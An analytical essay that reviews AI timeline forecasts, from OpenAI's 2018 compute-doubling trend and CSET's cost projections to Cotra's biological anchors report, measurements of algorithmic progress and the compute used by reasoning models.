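- Someone who believed in the two-year doubling would infer 1 ÷ 0.15 = 6.6 points for each tenfold increase in compute.
- Someone who had seen OpenAI's chart would infer 1 ÷ 1.06 = 0.94 points.

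The estimated return on compute falls about sevenfold. The forecast for the next year doesn't change, because 0.94 points per order of magnitude times 1.06 orders of magnitude is still one point. The forecasts differ once spending stops growing. Suppose human-level AI is 12 points away. Someone who believed in the two-year doubling would expect it in 12 years. If the fast growth instead lasts four years and compute then returns to a two-year doubling, AI gains four points in those four years and 0.14 points a year afterward. The remaining eight points take about 56 years.

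Garfinkel considered this the default interpretation because people usually see rising inputs as bad news in other fields. Drug companies, for example, worry that their spending has grown exponentially while the rate of drug discovery has held steady. He thought anyone who wanted to treat AI differently should explain why.

He did describe one way to do so. If human-level ability requires some threshold of compute, and reaching it is nearly sufficient, then fast growth could bring the date forward from perhaps ten years away to five. But this argument requires an estimate of the threshold from another source, a reason to think compute will reach it before growth ends, and a reason to think compute is almost all that is missing. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make all three convincing. He also noted that the chart tracks only the best-funded projects, so it has little bearing on future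 progress if the compute available to typical researchers matters more.

### How precisely could anyone measure ability?

A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2019, *On AI and Compute*, located the disagreement in a simple equation:

Capability = Compute × Algorithms

"Algorithms" here means how effectively a system uses its compute. When OpenAI's chart raised everyone's estimate of compute, at least one other estimate had to change. Garfinkel kept the same estimate of capability and lowered the one for algorithms. The reply's author had at first left the estimate for algorithms alone and concluded that AI must be more capable than it looked. Garfinkel's adjustment is necessary only if people knew precisely how capable AI was.

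The author conceded that lowering the estimate for algorithms was probably the right default, and the numbers above support this. If people had noticed only half of the progress since 2012, the return on compute would still fall by a factor of about 3.5 instead of seven. To cancel the fall entirely, they would need to have missed six-sevenths of the progress. Imprecise measurement therefore weakens Garfinkel's argument, but only severe imprecision would defeat it.

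The measurements in 2018 were very imprecise, though. The chart begins with a program that labels photographs and ends with AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go, and no test covers both. The reply's author calculated that AlphaZero, a close relative of AlphaGo Zero, had about as much computing power as a blackbird's brain. A commenter objected that blackbirds are far more impressive, since they solve new problems in the real world without millions of attempts. The author also preferred the blackbird, but compared AlphaZero's training to the bird's evolution, which also took a huge number of attempts. People who disagree this much about what a system can do will not agree on how much progress its compute produced.

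Another commenter argued that people who had extrapolated from visible progress, without knowing how fast compute was growing, should now expect AI later, but that people who had forecast from a threshold of compute had no reason to. The commenter had used a threshold, and preferred lower estimates of the brain's computing rate than Carey's. At 10^16 operations per second, 18 years of brain activity comes to roughly 10^25 operations. The commenter expected a training run of that size within five years even if growth slowed, followed by a wait for better algorithms.

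### CSET prices the trend

In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, repeated Carey's question with newer prices. They calculated that one petaflop/s-day would cost about $450 on Google's AI chips, rented at the advertised price and run at peak speed. GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, which comes to $1.65 million, but they thought the true cost was closer to $4.6 million because chips never run at their peak.

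They then estimated what the largest runs would cost if compute kept doubling every 3.4 months. By the end of 2021, the largest run would need just over a million petaflop/s-days and cost more than $450 million. By October 2022 it would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion laser laboratory, and by May 2023 as much as the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson. In October 2024 it would pass $450 billion, the same share of today's US economy as the Apollo programme took at its peak. In June 2026 it would cost more than the annual GDP of the United States.

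Cheaper computing would delay the last date only slightly, to November 2026 if the number of operations a dollar buys doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two. Chips would run out even earlier. CSET estimated that about 35 million AI chips went into data centres each year. At that rate, a single model would need all of them for three years by the end of 2025. If the number of chips were ten times higher, that point would come only a year later.

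Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years if it hadn't already. They described it as "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, which is too generous, because GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute that their trendline implied for its release date. By their own figures, GPT-3 used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet had almost eight years earlier, which gives a doubling time of nearly five months.

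They also compared the growth in compute with the improvement in methods. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 25-fold, or 1.4 orders of magnitude, while the compute used in the largest runs rose by 5.5 orders of magnitude. Better methods therefore supplied about a fifth of the combined gain, at least in image recognition. If a fifth of each year's progress in the 12-point example comes from better methods and continues after compute growth slows, human-level AI arrives in about 30 years instead of 60. The size of Garfinkel's slowdown depends heavily on this share, which nobody had measured outside a few tasks.

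Lohn and Musser expected growth in compute to slow, leaving future progress to rest more on better algorithms and on applications. They advised governments to invest in attracting and training researchers rather than simply outspending rivals on compute.

### What happened to the trend

AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017, 93 months before xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have doubled 27 times in that period, to about 3 × 10^31 FLOP per training run. The table compares the extended trend with estimates from Epoch AI.

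| Model | Date | 2018 trend (FLOP) | Epoch's estimate (FLOP) | Trend too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 290 times |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 9 × 10^28 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4,400 times |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 1 × 10^31 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 22,000 times |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 3 × 10^31 | 5 × 10^26 | 55,000 times |

The trend had broken by 2020, when GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Had the trend continued, the largest training run would have passed 10^26 FLOP in mid-2020. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first model to pass that level was Grok-3, almost five years later.

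The errors in these estimates are too small to explain the gap. Epoch rates its GPT-4 figure as low-precision, and when it infers a model's compute from test scores, it is off by a factor of about 2.2 on average. A secret run could be larger than Grok 4, but one on the trend would have cost about $27 trillion at Grok 4's price per operation. The trend's starting point matters more than these uncertainties. CSET's fitted line runs well below one drawn from AlphaGo Zero, but extending it to July 2025 gives about 5 × 10^29 FLOP, which is still a thousand times too high.

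Training compute kept growing, by a factor of about 3,100 between AlphaGo Zero and Grok 4, or one doubling every eight months. A larger dataset would have given a much better forecast. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) used more than 100 systems and found that training compute doubled every six months from 2010 to 2022, and every ten months from late 2015 for a separate group of very large models. Starting from AlphaGo Zero, the ten-month rate gives 1 × 10^26 FLOP for July 2025, a fifth of the actual figure. The study's data cover more than half of those years, so this isn't a fully independent test.

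AI systems kept becoming more capable after 2018. That year, Brockman's leading example of progress was a program that played a video game at semi-professional level, and he listed devising and performing scientific experiments among the tasks for future systems. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have built an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI used its own metrics, so the claim is weak evidence of the exact level reached. But systems that write software and do research-level mathematics are clearly far beyond anything on the 2018 chart. It is much harder to establish whether progress was faster or slower after 2018, because no single scale of ability covers 2012 to 2026.

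### How the readings held up

The predictions that the trend would end were right, but cost did not end it in the way Carey and CSET described. Growth slowed when the largest runs still cost millions of dollars. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's cost estimates, in which the most expensive known run as of July 2026 had cost hundreds of millions, a small fraction of Carey's $20 billion limit. Companies could have paid more. OpenAI's spending on computing rose from about $30 million in 2017 to a projected $50 billion in 2026, according to Brockman's testimony, reported in Quartz (2026). The 2026 figure covers all its experiments, training and users, and no developer is known to have spent anything close to it on one run. Carey's limits held as upper bounds, but they were poor guides to when growth would slow.

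Grok 4's training took about 5.8 million petaflop/s-days, close to the 7 million that he gave for 18 years of a human brain, but roughly four years after the trend would have reached that level, in about 2021. *On AI and Compute* was more accurate. It allowed five years for training to pass 10^25 FLOP, and GPT-4's did so within that time, in 2023. Neither model could do everything an 18-year-old can, although both exceeded most 18-year-olds at some academic tasks. Both forecasts were conditional on algorithms being as efficient as a brain, and reaching the compute milestone did not settle whether they were.

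Garfinkel correctly predicted that compute growth would slow, but the result has not been disappointing so far, partly because growth slowed less than his argument required. If compute had returned to a two-year doubling after AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run in July 2025 would have been about 200 times smaller than Grok 4's. Since 2020, training compute for the largest language models has grown about 5x a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, which is two-thirds of the 2018 rate.

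The rest of the reason is that developers began using compute differently. AlphaGo Zero's enormous training run produced skill at one game. Transformers then let developers use similar amounts of compute to train models on general text, so that each operation contributed to many abilities at once. Garfinkel had made his forecast conditional on no major change to the status quo, and this was a major change. It also undermines the sevenfold cut, because a return on compute estimated from image classifiers and Go programs had little bearing on language models. The same objection applies to anyone who used the chart to argue that AGI was near.

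CSET's forecast of a slowdown came true, but its advice looks poor in hindsight. A later CSET report, outlined in CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, found that compute for the largest models was growing more slowly at the start of the 2020s and that demand for them seemed to be slowing too. Yet the compute used in the largest training run grew another 1,600-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4. Total capacity also grew quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Better algorithms mattered as much as Lohn and Musser expected, but companies used them alongside far more compute rather than in place of it.

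The argument for preparing held up best, because Amodei and Hernandez had not tied it to the trend. A government that started safety research in 2018 because it expected runs of 10^31 FLOP would have been wrong about the compute by more than four orders of magnitude, but the research would still have been worthwhile. However, an argument that survives so large an error gives little guidance on how to prepare. It would have justified starting work in 2018 whether the danger was five years away or fifty, and those two cases call for very different amounts of money and different kinds of work.

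## The biological anchors report of 2020: accurate on hardware, wrong on the date

Carey had compared growth in training compute with a few biological milestones, such as 18 years of brain activity. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, developed this idea into a model that gives a probability for every year. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), became one of the best-known AI forecasts of the early 2020s.

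"TAI" stands for transformative AI, which Cotra defined as AI with at least as profound an impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Her model estimates when a developer could afford to train a single AI system that would have that impact if many copies of it were run. It doesn't estimate how long the developer would then take to build the system.

### Six estimates of the compute required

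Cotra first asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. Nobody had trained one, so she took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing it. She worked out six defensible ways to count that, which she called anchors, and gave each a probability of being roughly right.

| Anchor | Assumption | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
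|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about 1,000 times the computation of a brain's first 32 years | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and feedback after 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
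| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all animal nervous systems have performed | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Training takes more than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

For the lifetime anchor, she multiplied a brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s by the 10^9 seconds (32 years) from birth to peak productivity, which gives 10^24 FLOP. Machines learn from much more data than people do (GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read), so she multiplied by 1,000, for a median of 10^27. But if training took so little compute, some company would probably have done it already. She therefore ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP, the compute used to train DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar, and discounted everything up to 10^27. This moved the median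 to 10^28.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that 10^21 creatures were alive at any time and that each computed, on average, about as much as a nematode worm (10^4 FLOP/s). Over 10^16 seconds of evolution, that comes to 10^41 FLOP.

The three horizon anchors carry 65% of the weight. They share one formula:

Training compute = computation per second of experience × effective horizon length × number of data points

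Cotra assumed that a transformative model would use 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience, ten times her brain estimate. A network of that size would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, and the scaling laws of 2020 implied that it needed roughly 22 trillion data points. The effective horizon length is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. When a model learns to predict the next word, that is about a second. When it learns a skill that takes people months to master, it could be months. With the short-horizon median of 32 seconds, the formula gives:

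10^16 × 32 × 2.2 × 10^13 ≈ 7 × 10^30 FLOP

This is close to the 10^31 in the table. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and one of her calculations shows why. Suppose a fixed share of the training data teaches skills that take a second, the same share of the remainder teaches skills that take ten times as long, and so on up to 32 years. An 80% share gives an effective horizon of 15 minutes, while a 20% share gives 4.4 years and requires about 150,000 times as much training compute. In 2020, nobody had evidence that favoured one share over the other.

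She could partly test the genome anchor. Mice have about as much genetic information as people, so the same reasoning implied that a training run costing about $2 million could produce a model that learns new video games as quickly as a person. Researchers had tried to build such models and failed, which is one reason she gave the anchor only 10% of the weight.

The medians alone span 13 orders of magnitude, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew by nine orders of magnitude between AlexNet in 2012 and Grok 4 in 2025.

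### From a compute requirement to a date

Cotra then needed three forecasts to work out when a developer could afford each amount:

- **Price-performance:** a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020. That would double every 2.5 years until it reached about 10^24.
- **Spending:** the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. After that, spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.
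- **Algorithmic progress:** the compute required would halve every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, until total savings reached a ceiling between 100-fold and 100,000-fold.

*Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* explains that Cotra forecast spending by estimating what companies would pay for a whole project, then what share would go to the final training run. She based her ceiling of 1% of GDP on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

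The medium-horizon anchor shows how these forecasts combine. In 2025, the spending limit is $1 billion and a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP, so a developer can afford 4 × 10^26 FLOP. By about 2044, the limit is about $430 billion and a dollar buys about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, so a developer can afford 3 × 10^31 FLOP. Algorithmic progress has by then reached its ceiling for this anchor, a thousandfold saving, which lowers the requirement from 3 × 10^34 FLOP to the same 3 × 10^31.

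Cotra's model makes this comparison for every possible requirement, not just the medians. The probability for a given year is the share of the weighted distribution that a developer could afford by then. Epoch AI's guide to the report gives the results as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid false precision.

She revised her forecast in 2022 to a median of 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050, according to Epoch AI. Her main reason was a lower bar for transformative AI. She had pictured a model that could do nearly all remote work, especially science, but now thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, because those systems could then help automate the rest. She also thought such a model might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made short horizons more plausible.

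### The dispute over the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that the brain's computation reflects how evolution happened to build it and is no guide to what an unknown method would need. By the same logic, he wrote, one could predict AGI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts, because the brain runs on 20 watts. He also expected researchers to find a new approach well before 2050 if the current one would take that long. He offered few dates of his own. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, mentions only a half-serious bet at even odds on 2030.

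Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. But in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* he argued that the method could still set limits on the date. Training one enormous model with the methods of 2020 is a brute-force approach, so its cost is a rough upper limit on what transformative AI requires. If researchers find a better method, transformative AI arrives earlier and the limit still holds.

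Cotra's numbers support this use of the report. In her model, a developer in 2100 can spend about $2 trillion on training, which buys 2 × 10^36 FLOP at 10^24 FLOP per dollar. By then, algorithmic progress has cut the evolution anchor to 10^36 FLOP. So even someone who thought training would take as much computation as evolution should have seen transformative AI this century as a real possibility. But a planner who knows only that it could arrive by 2100 can't tell whether to prepare for 2030 or 2080. Readers who wanted to know that used the report's median date, which Karnofsky's defence doesn't cover.

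Carl Shulman, a researcher who had advised Cotra, defended the focus on compute by arguing that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so compute probably explained more of the progress. Later estimates narrowly support his argument. If compute grew 3.6x a year and algorithmic progress added 3x, compute supplied 54% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

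Matthew Barnett doubted that the report narrowed the uncertainty much. In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, he noted that Cotra's full distribution covers more than 20 orders of magnitude. A quick calculation supports him. Spreading belief evenly across the orders of magnitude from 10^24 to 10^44 FLOP gives a median of 10^34, about a third of Cotra's figure for her most likely anchor. Her work on the anchors therefore did little to move the middle of the distribution. It did more at the ends, where she gave reasons to doubt that training would take less compute than existing runs or more than evolution. This is another reason to use the report to set limits.

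### How the inputs compared with reality

Cotra's forecast implied that the largest training run of 2025 would use 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26. Her forecast was far closer than the trend in OpenAI's "AI and Compute".

Two of Cotra's errors partly cancelled out. Grok 4 cost about $500 million, half of what she expected, and each dollar bought about 10^18 FLOP, two and a half times what she expected. Both forecasts were still good for ones made in 2020. In a forecasting tournament held in 2022, the median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run of 2024 was only $35 million.

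Alexander returned to the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He argued that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible, even though most of the assumptions had held up. He relied on a 2025 review by John Crox, which compared the inputs to Cotra's report and to Tom Davidson's 2023 update with Epoch's data and projections. Both forecasters were close to Epoch's figures on spending and price-performance, but neither accounted for training runs getting longer. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they estimated at about 30% a year and Epoch at about 200%.

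| Annual growth | Expected | Epoch's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8x | 3.6x |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x |

The expected figure for training compute is about 2.8x, which is the total of 3.6x divided by 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress explains about three-quarters of the gap in effective compute. Faster growth in training compute explains the rest, about 1.3x a year, which is close to the 1.4x annual growth in the length of training runs.

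An error in an annual rate compounds. Over five years, the two rates of algorithmic progress give:

- 1.3^5 ≈ 4
- 3^5 ≈ 243

By 2025, a given amount of compute was therefore worth about 65 times as much as Cotra's rate implied.

She had warned about this input, writing that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of AlexNet, which found that the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy halved every 16 months, or fell by a factor of 1.7 a year. She slowed this to a halving every two to three years, because researchers can optimise directly for a simple test but not for a transformative model that nobody has built. With the study's original rate, she would have projected a five-year gain of about 14-fold. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment therefore accounts for about 30% of the error, and the choice of study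 for the other 70%.

A reader had already questioned the rate in a 2022 comment on Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, saying they had heard that newer data showed efficiency doubling every year. Even that rate would have given only a 32-fold gain over five years.

### Would correcting one number have fixed the forecast?

When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the date for AGI moved to 2030. Alexander concluded that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. He doesn't discuss Cotra's ceilings, and whether his conclusion holds for her original model depends on them. The table shows the same calculation for the medium-horizon anchor, starting from 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025.

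| Change to Cotra's inputs | Year the anchor becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| None | 2044 |
| Algorithmic progress of 3x a year, with the thousandfold ceiling | 2044 |
| Algorithmic progress of 3x a year, with no ceiling | 2032 |
| The same, with training compute growing 3.6x a year | 2030 |

Raising the rate of algorithmic progress without raising its ceiling does not change the date. At 3x a year, progress reaches the thousandfold ceiling in 2026 instead of 2040, but the developer must still wait until 2044 for the hardware. The ceiling mattered as much as the rate, and Cotra had even less evidence for it. Nobody knows whether there is a ceiling near a thousandfold. If Epoch's rate has held since 2020, total savings will pass that level within months, so researchers should soon be able to test for a ceiling there.

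Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor matter less. At Cotra's rates for the years after 2025, effective compute grows about 2.6x a year, so each order of magnitude takes 2.4 years. At 10.7x a year, each takes about one year, and the time needed to cover the 13 orders of magnitude between the lifetime and evolution anchors falls from about 31 years to 13. But the fast rate can't last that long. The 2030 date already requires a training run about 500 times the size of Grok 4's, and reaching the long-horizon anchor at that pace would cost trillions of dollars.

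A result of 2030 also does not yet show that the model works. Alexander noted that it matches current opinion, but current opinion is another forecast. The AI researchers in the survey cited earlier gave a median of 2047, within five years of Cotra's 2052.

### Who has the better of the argument?

Later in February 2026, a critic on the forum LessWrong replied to what they called Alexander's half-defence, making three main points. The first was that averaging several guesses works only if the process that produced them is sound, and an anchor made up mostly of nematodes suggests that it wasn't. The second was that developers had found a new source of progress by letting models reason for longer before answering, which is the sort of change Yudkowsky had warned about. The third was that Yudkowsky had been right about the date and Cotra had been wrong.

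The point about averaging is the strongest. The product of five rough guesses can be fairly accurate if each is within a factor of two, because some will be too high and others too low. By the critic's calculation, the typical combined error is a factor of about 4.6. Cotra's guesses about the compute requirement were not that close to each other, and her guess about algorithmic progress was an annual rate, so its error grew every year. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher who reviewed the report in 2022, made the related criticism that the model was overconfident because it used single values for the halving times instead of ranges. This helps explain why Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates that many forecasters now consider likely.

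The evolution anchor distorted the forecast less than the critic suggests. According to Alexander, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and a model with only the middle anchor gives nearly the same date. This answers the complaint about nematodes, but it also means that the other five anchors had little effect on the median.

Alexander treats reasoning models as a real change, but one too small to matter on a scale of many orders of magnitude. They do make training compute a worse guide to ability, since a developer can now get better results from a model by using more compute each time it runs. But they are still neural networks trained on huge amounts of data and compute, so they fit Cotra's picture better than Yudkowsky's argument that a new method would make the old calculation irrelevant.

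It is too early to judge the dates, because transformative AI has not arrived. Yudkowsky expected it before 2050, and opinion has moved in his direction, but he gave too few numbers for anyone to score his forecast. Progress has also come mainly from scaling up the existing approach, while much of his argument depended on a new one.

Alexander wrongly argues that the short-horizon anchor is ruled out because AI can already do tasks that take people hours and is still not transformative. He confuses METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, with Cotra's effective horizon length, which is how long a model must act in training before it gets useful feedback. Developers train today's models mostly to predict the next token, with later practice on longer tasks, so the models' ability to do hours of work is evidence for short effective horizons. Giving the short-horizon anchor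 all the weight, with Cotra's other inputs unchanged, would have moved her date to about 2036.

Overall, Alexander explains what went wrong better than Yudkowsky does. Because Cotra divided the problem into price, spending and algorithms, a later reviewer could find the faulty input and replace it, which Yudkowsky's argument doesn't allow. But Yudkowsky is right that the report could not support a median date. At the time, Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, which reuses part of the model, replaced the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet with his own and got a median of about 2030. Two informed people could use the same model and get medians 20 years apart. When Cotra released the report, she herself described her estimates in *Draft report on AI timelines* as "very much in flux".

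### Measuring algorithmic progress

This input contributed most to the report's error, so it matters how well it can be measured. Hernandez and Brown retrained newer models to a fixed accuracy, which gives a clean comparison but is expensive and covers only a few models and one task.

Other researchers instead collect results from many published models and fit a scaling law that includes the date. Anson Ho and colleagues did this in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), using more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given prediction error halved about every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.8x a year, with a range of 1.8x to 5.3x, close to the figure in Alexander's retrospective. The method's weakness is that newer models also tend to be larger, so the fit has to separate the effect of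 date from the effect of size.

Estimates of algorithmic progress from 2025 and 2026 run from about 3x to 60x a year, largely because they measure different things. The low figures measure the reduction in compute needed to reach a given prediction error as methods improve. The highest measure how quickly later models match the test scores of a recent frontier model. Catching up is easier than leading because developers can train a small model on text written by a larger one, and the small model's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the larger one. They can also choose training data that resembles the tests. Training models to reason at length can also raise test scores sharply with little effect on prediction error.

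Measured progress can also vary by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks, according to Alexander. He thinks Cotra erred because matching AlexNet had become easy.

Cotra's model provides a check on the highest figure, 60x a year. Five years of progress at that rate would cut the medium-horizon requirement from 3 × 10^34 FLOP to about 4 × 10^25. Grok 4 used 13 times that and did not transform the world. Either the medium-horizon anchor is far too low or 60x is the wrong rate to use with it. The wrong rate is the more likely explanation, because 60x is a rate for catching up with existing models and does not apply to an ability that no model has yet reached.

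### When better methods depend on more hardware

There is also evidence that much of the measured progress appears only at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that the work of Ho's team implied for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Those innovations explained less than a tenfold gain, and others that they surveyed added less than another tenfold. When they compared models across a range of sizes, they could account for a gain of about 6,900-fold. Most of that gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, with transformers, whose advantage grew as the models got larger.

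A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that, with an old method, error falls in proportion to compute to the power −0.04, and with a new method to the power −0.05. The two perform equally well at some small amount of compute. To match the old method at a larger amount, the new one needs less, and the saving is:

Saving = (compute used by the old method ÷ compute at which the two are equal)^0.2

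The saving is tenfold at 100,000 times the starting compute and a hundredfold at ten billion times. If developers increase compute 5x a year, the saving grows by about 1.4x a year (5^0.2), even if nobody has a new idea. A researcher comparing models over time would record this as algorithmic progress, though the developers got it by buying more chips.

This suggests another explanation for Cotra's error. Hernandez and Brown held performance at AlexNet's level, so newer models needed less compute and stayed small. Their data therefore could not show gains that appear only in large models. In experiments by Gundlach's team, the gain for small models was under 100-fold in 11 years, or at most 1.5x a year. Cotra's 1.3x was a reasonable estimate for small models, but she applied it to the largest ones.

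It also undermines the assumption that compute growth and algorithmic progress can change independently, which Cotra, Davidson and Alexander all make when they multiply the two. If much of the 3x algorithmic progress depends on models getting larger, that figure reflects a period when training compute was rising several-fold each year. A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow should therefore lower the estimate of algorithmic progress too.

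## Reasoning models: ability rose while the largest training runs did not grow

Carey, Cotra and most other forecasters who used training compute expected a more capable model to need a larger training run. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, after training it with about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, scored much higher than GPT-4.5 but probably used less training compute.

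### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 compared

OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimated the size of the cluster, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. It arrived at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s (Nvidia's main data-centre GPU at the time) running for 90 to 165 days. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are 63,000 chips and 122 days. If an H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s and averages a third of that in practice, the run took:

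63,000 chips × 122 days × 86,400 seconds × 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s ≈ 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP

Using the low ends of both ranges gives 1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the high ends give 4.7 × 10^26.

The evidence for GPT-5 is less direct. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-5 used less, though the exact numbers are uncertain. Most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, or under about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-5 was one of them, but if it was, it used less than even the lowest estimate for GPT-4.5.

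The difference in ability is much clearer. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of 126.2 and GPT-4.5 a score of 137.6, with a 90% interval of 134.9 to 139.4. GPT-5's score is set at 150 by definition. Ten times the compute and two years of better methods added about 11 points between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 added another 12 in just over five months.

GPT-4.5 performed at least as well as its size would predict. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a trend to eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and found GPT-4.5 on or above it. OpenAI's problem was that competitors had found a cheaper way to improve their models. Epoch analyst Josh You says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller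 Anthropic model.

Training models to reason at length before answering was a way to improve them with less compute. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, allows a cleaner comparison than GPT-5 because Epoch presumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o. Epoch estimates that the extra training took between 1% and 30% of GPT-4o's compute.

| Model | ECI | Training compute relative to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
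| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 129.1 | 1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 137.6 | about 4 to 22 times |
| o1 | 142.7 | 1.01 to 1.3 times |

A much larger model scored 8.5 points higher than GPT-4o, while a model the same size as GPT-4o that was trained to reason scored 13.6 points higher. Ranking these two models by training compute would put them in the wrong order, even if Epoch's estimates are off by several-fold.

### Compute that the usual count leaves out

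Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a stage called pre-training. To make a reasoning model, they then use reinforcement learning (RL) on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions with known results or code that must pass tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training adjusts its parameters to make the successful attempts more likely.

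The rule of six operations per parameter per token was designed for pre-training, where about two operations go to predicting the token and four to adjusting the parameters. In RL, the model must also write the text it learns from, which takes two operations per parameter for every token, including tokens in attempts that teach it little. It may write 10,000 tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right, whereas pre-training gives it feedback on every token. Toby Ord of Oxford University, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pre-training.

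Leaving RL out of the count of training compute made little difference at first because, according to Epoch AI, developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on everything after it. The new RL methods of late 2024 then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch's example, a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training could be matched with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of later training. Epoch describes the tenfold reduction as a rough estimate, based on limited data, that varies between benchmarks.

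OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But each attempt at a problem takes more compute with a larger model, and developers need time to write good problems and test the training method. Epoch thinks competition left OpenAI too little time, so OpenAI did as much RL as it could on a smaller model. If so, the fall in training compute was temporary, and Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5.

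Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer. Ord estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, could make good use of about 30 times as many tokens as its predecessor. Using that many tokens multiplies the compute for an answer by about 30 but adds nothing to training compute.

Training compute also leaves out experimental runs. Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024. GPT-4.5's final run accounted for at most $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of that amount, using the highest estimates for its chips, duration and hourly price. Research and training spending was projected to reach about $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5. Comparing the two models therefore provides good evidence against using the final training run to predict ability,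 but weak evidence that progress no longer depends on compute.

### How much faster ability rose

Epoch finds that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Over two years, that difference adds up to 16 points, about the gap between GPT-4 and o1.

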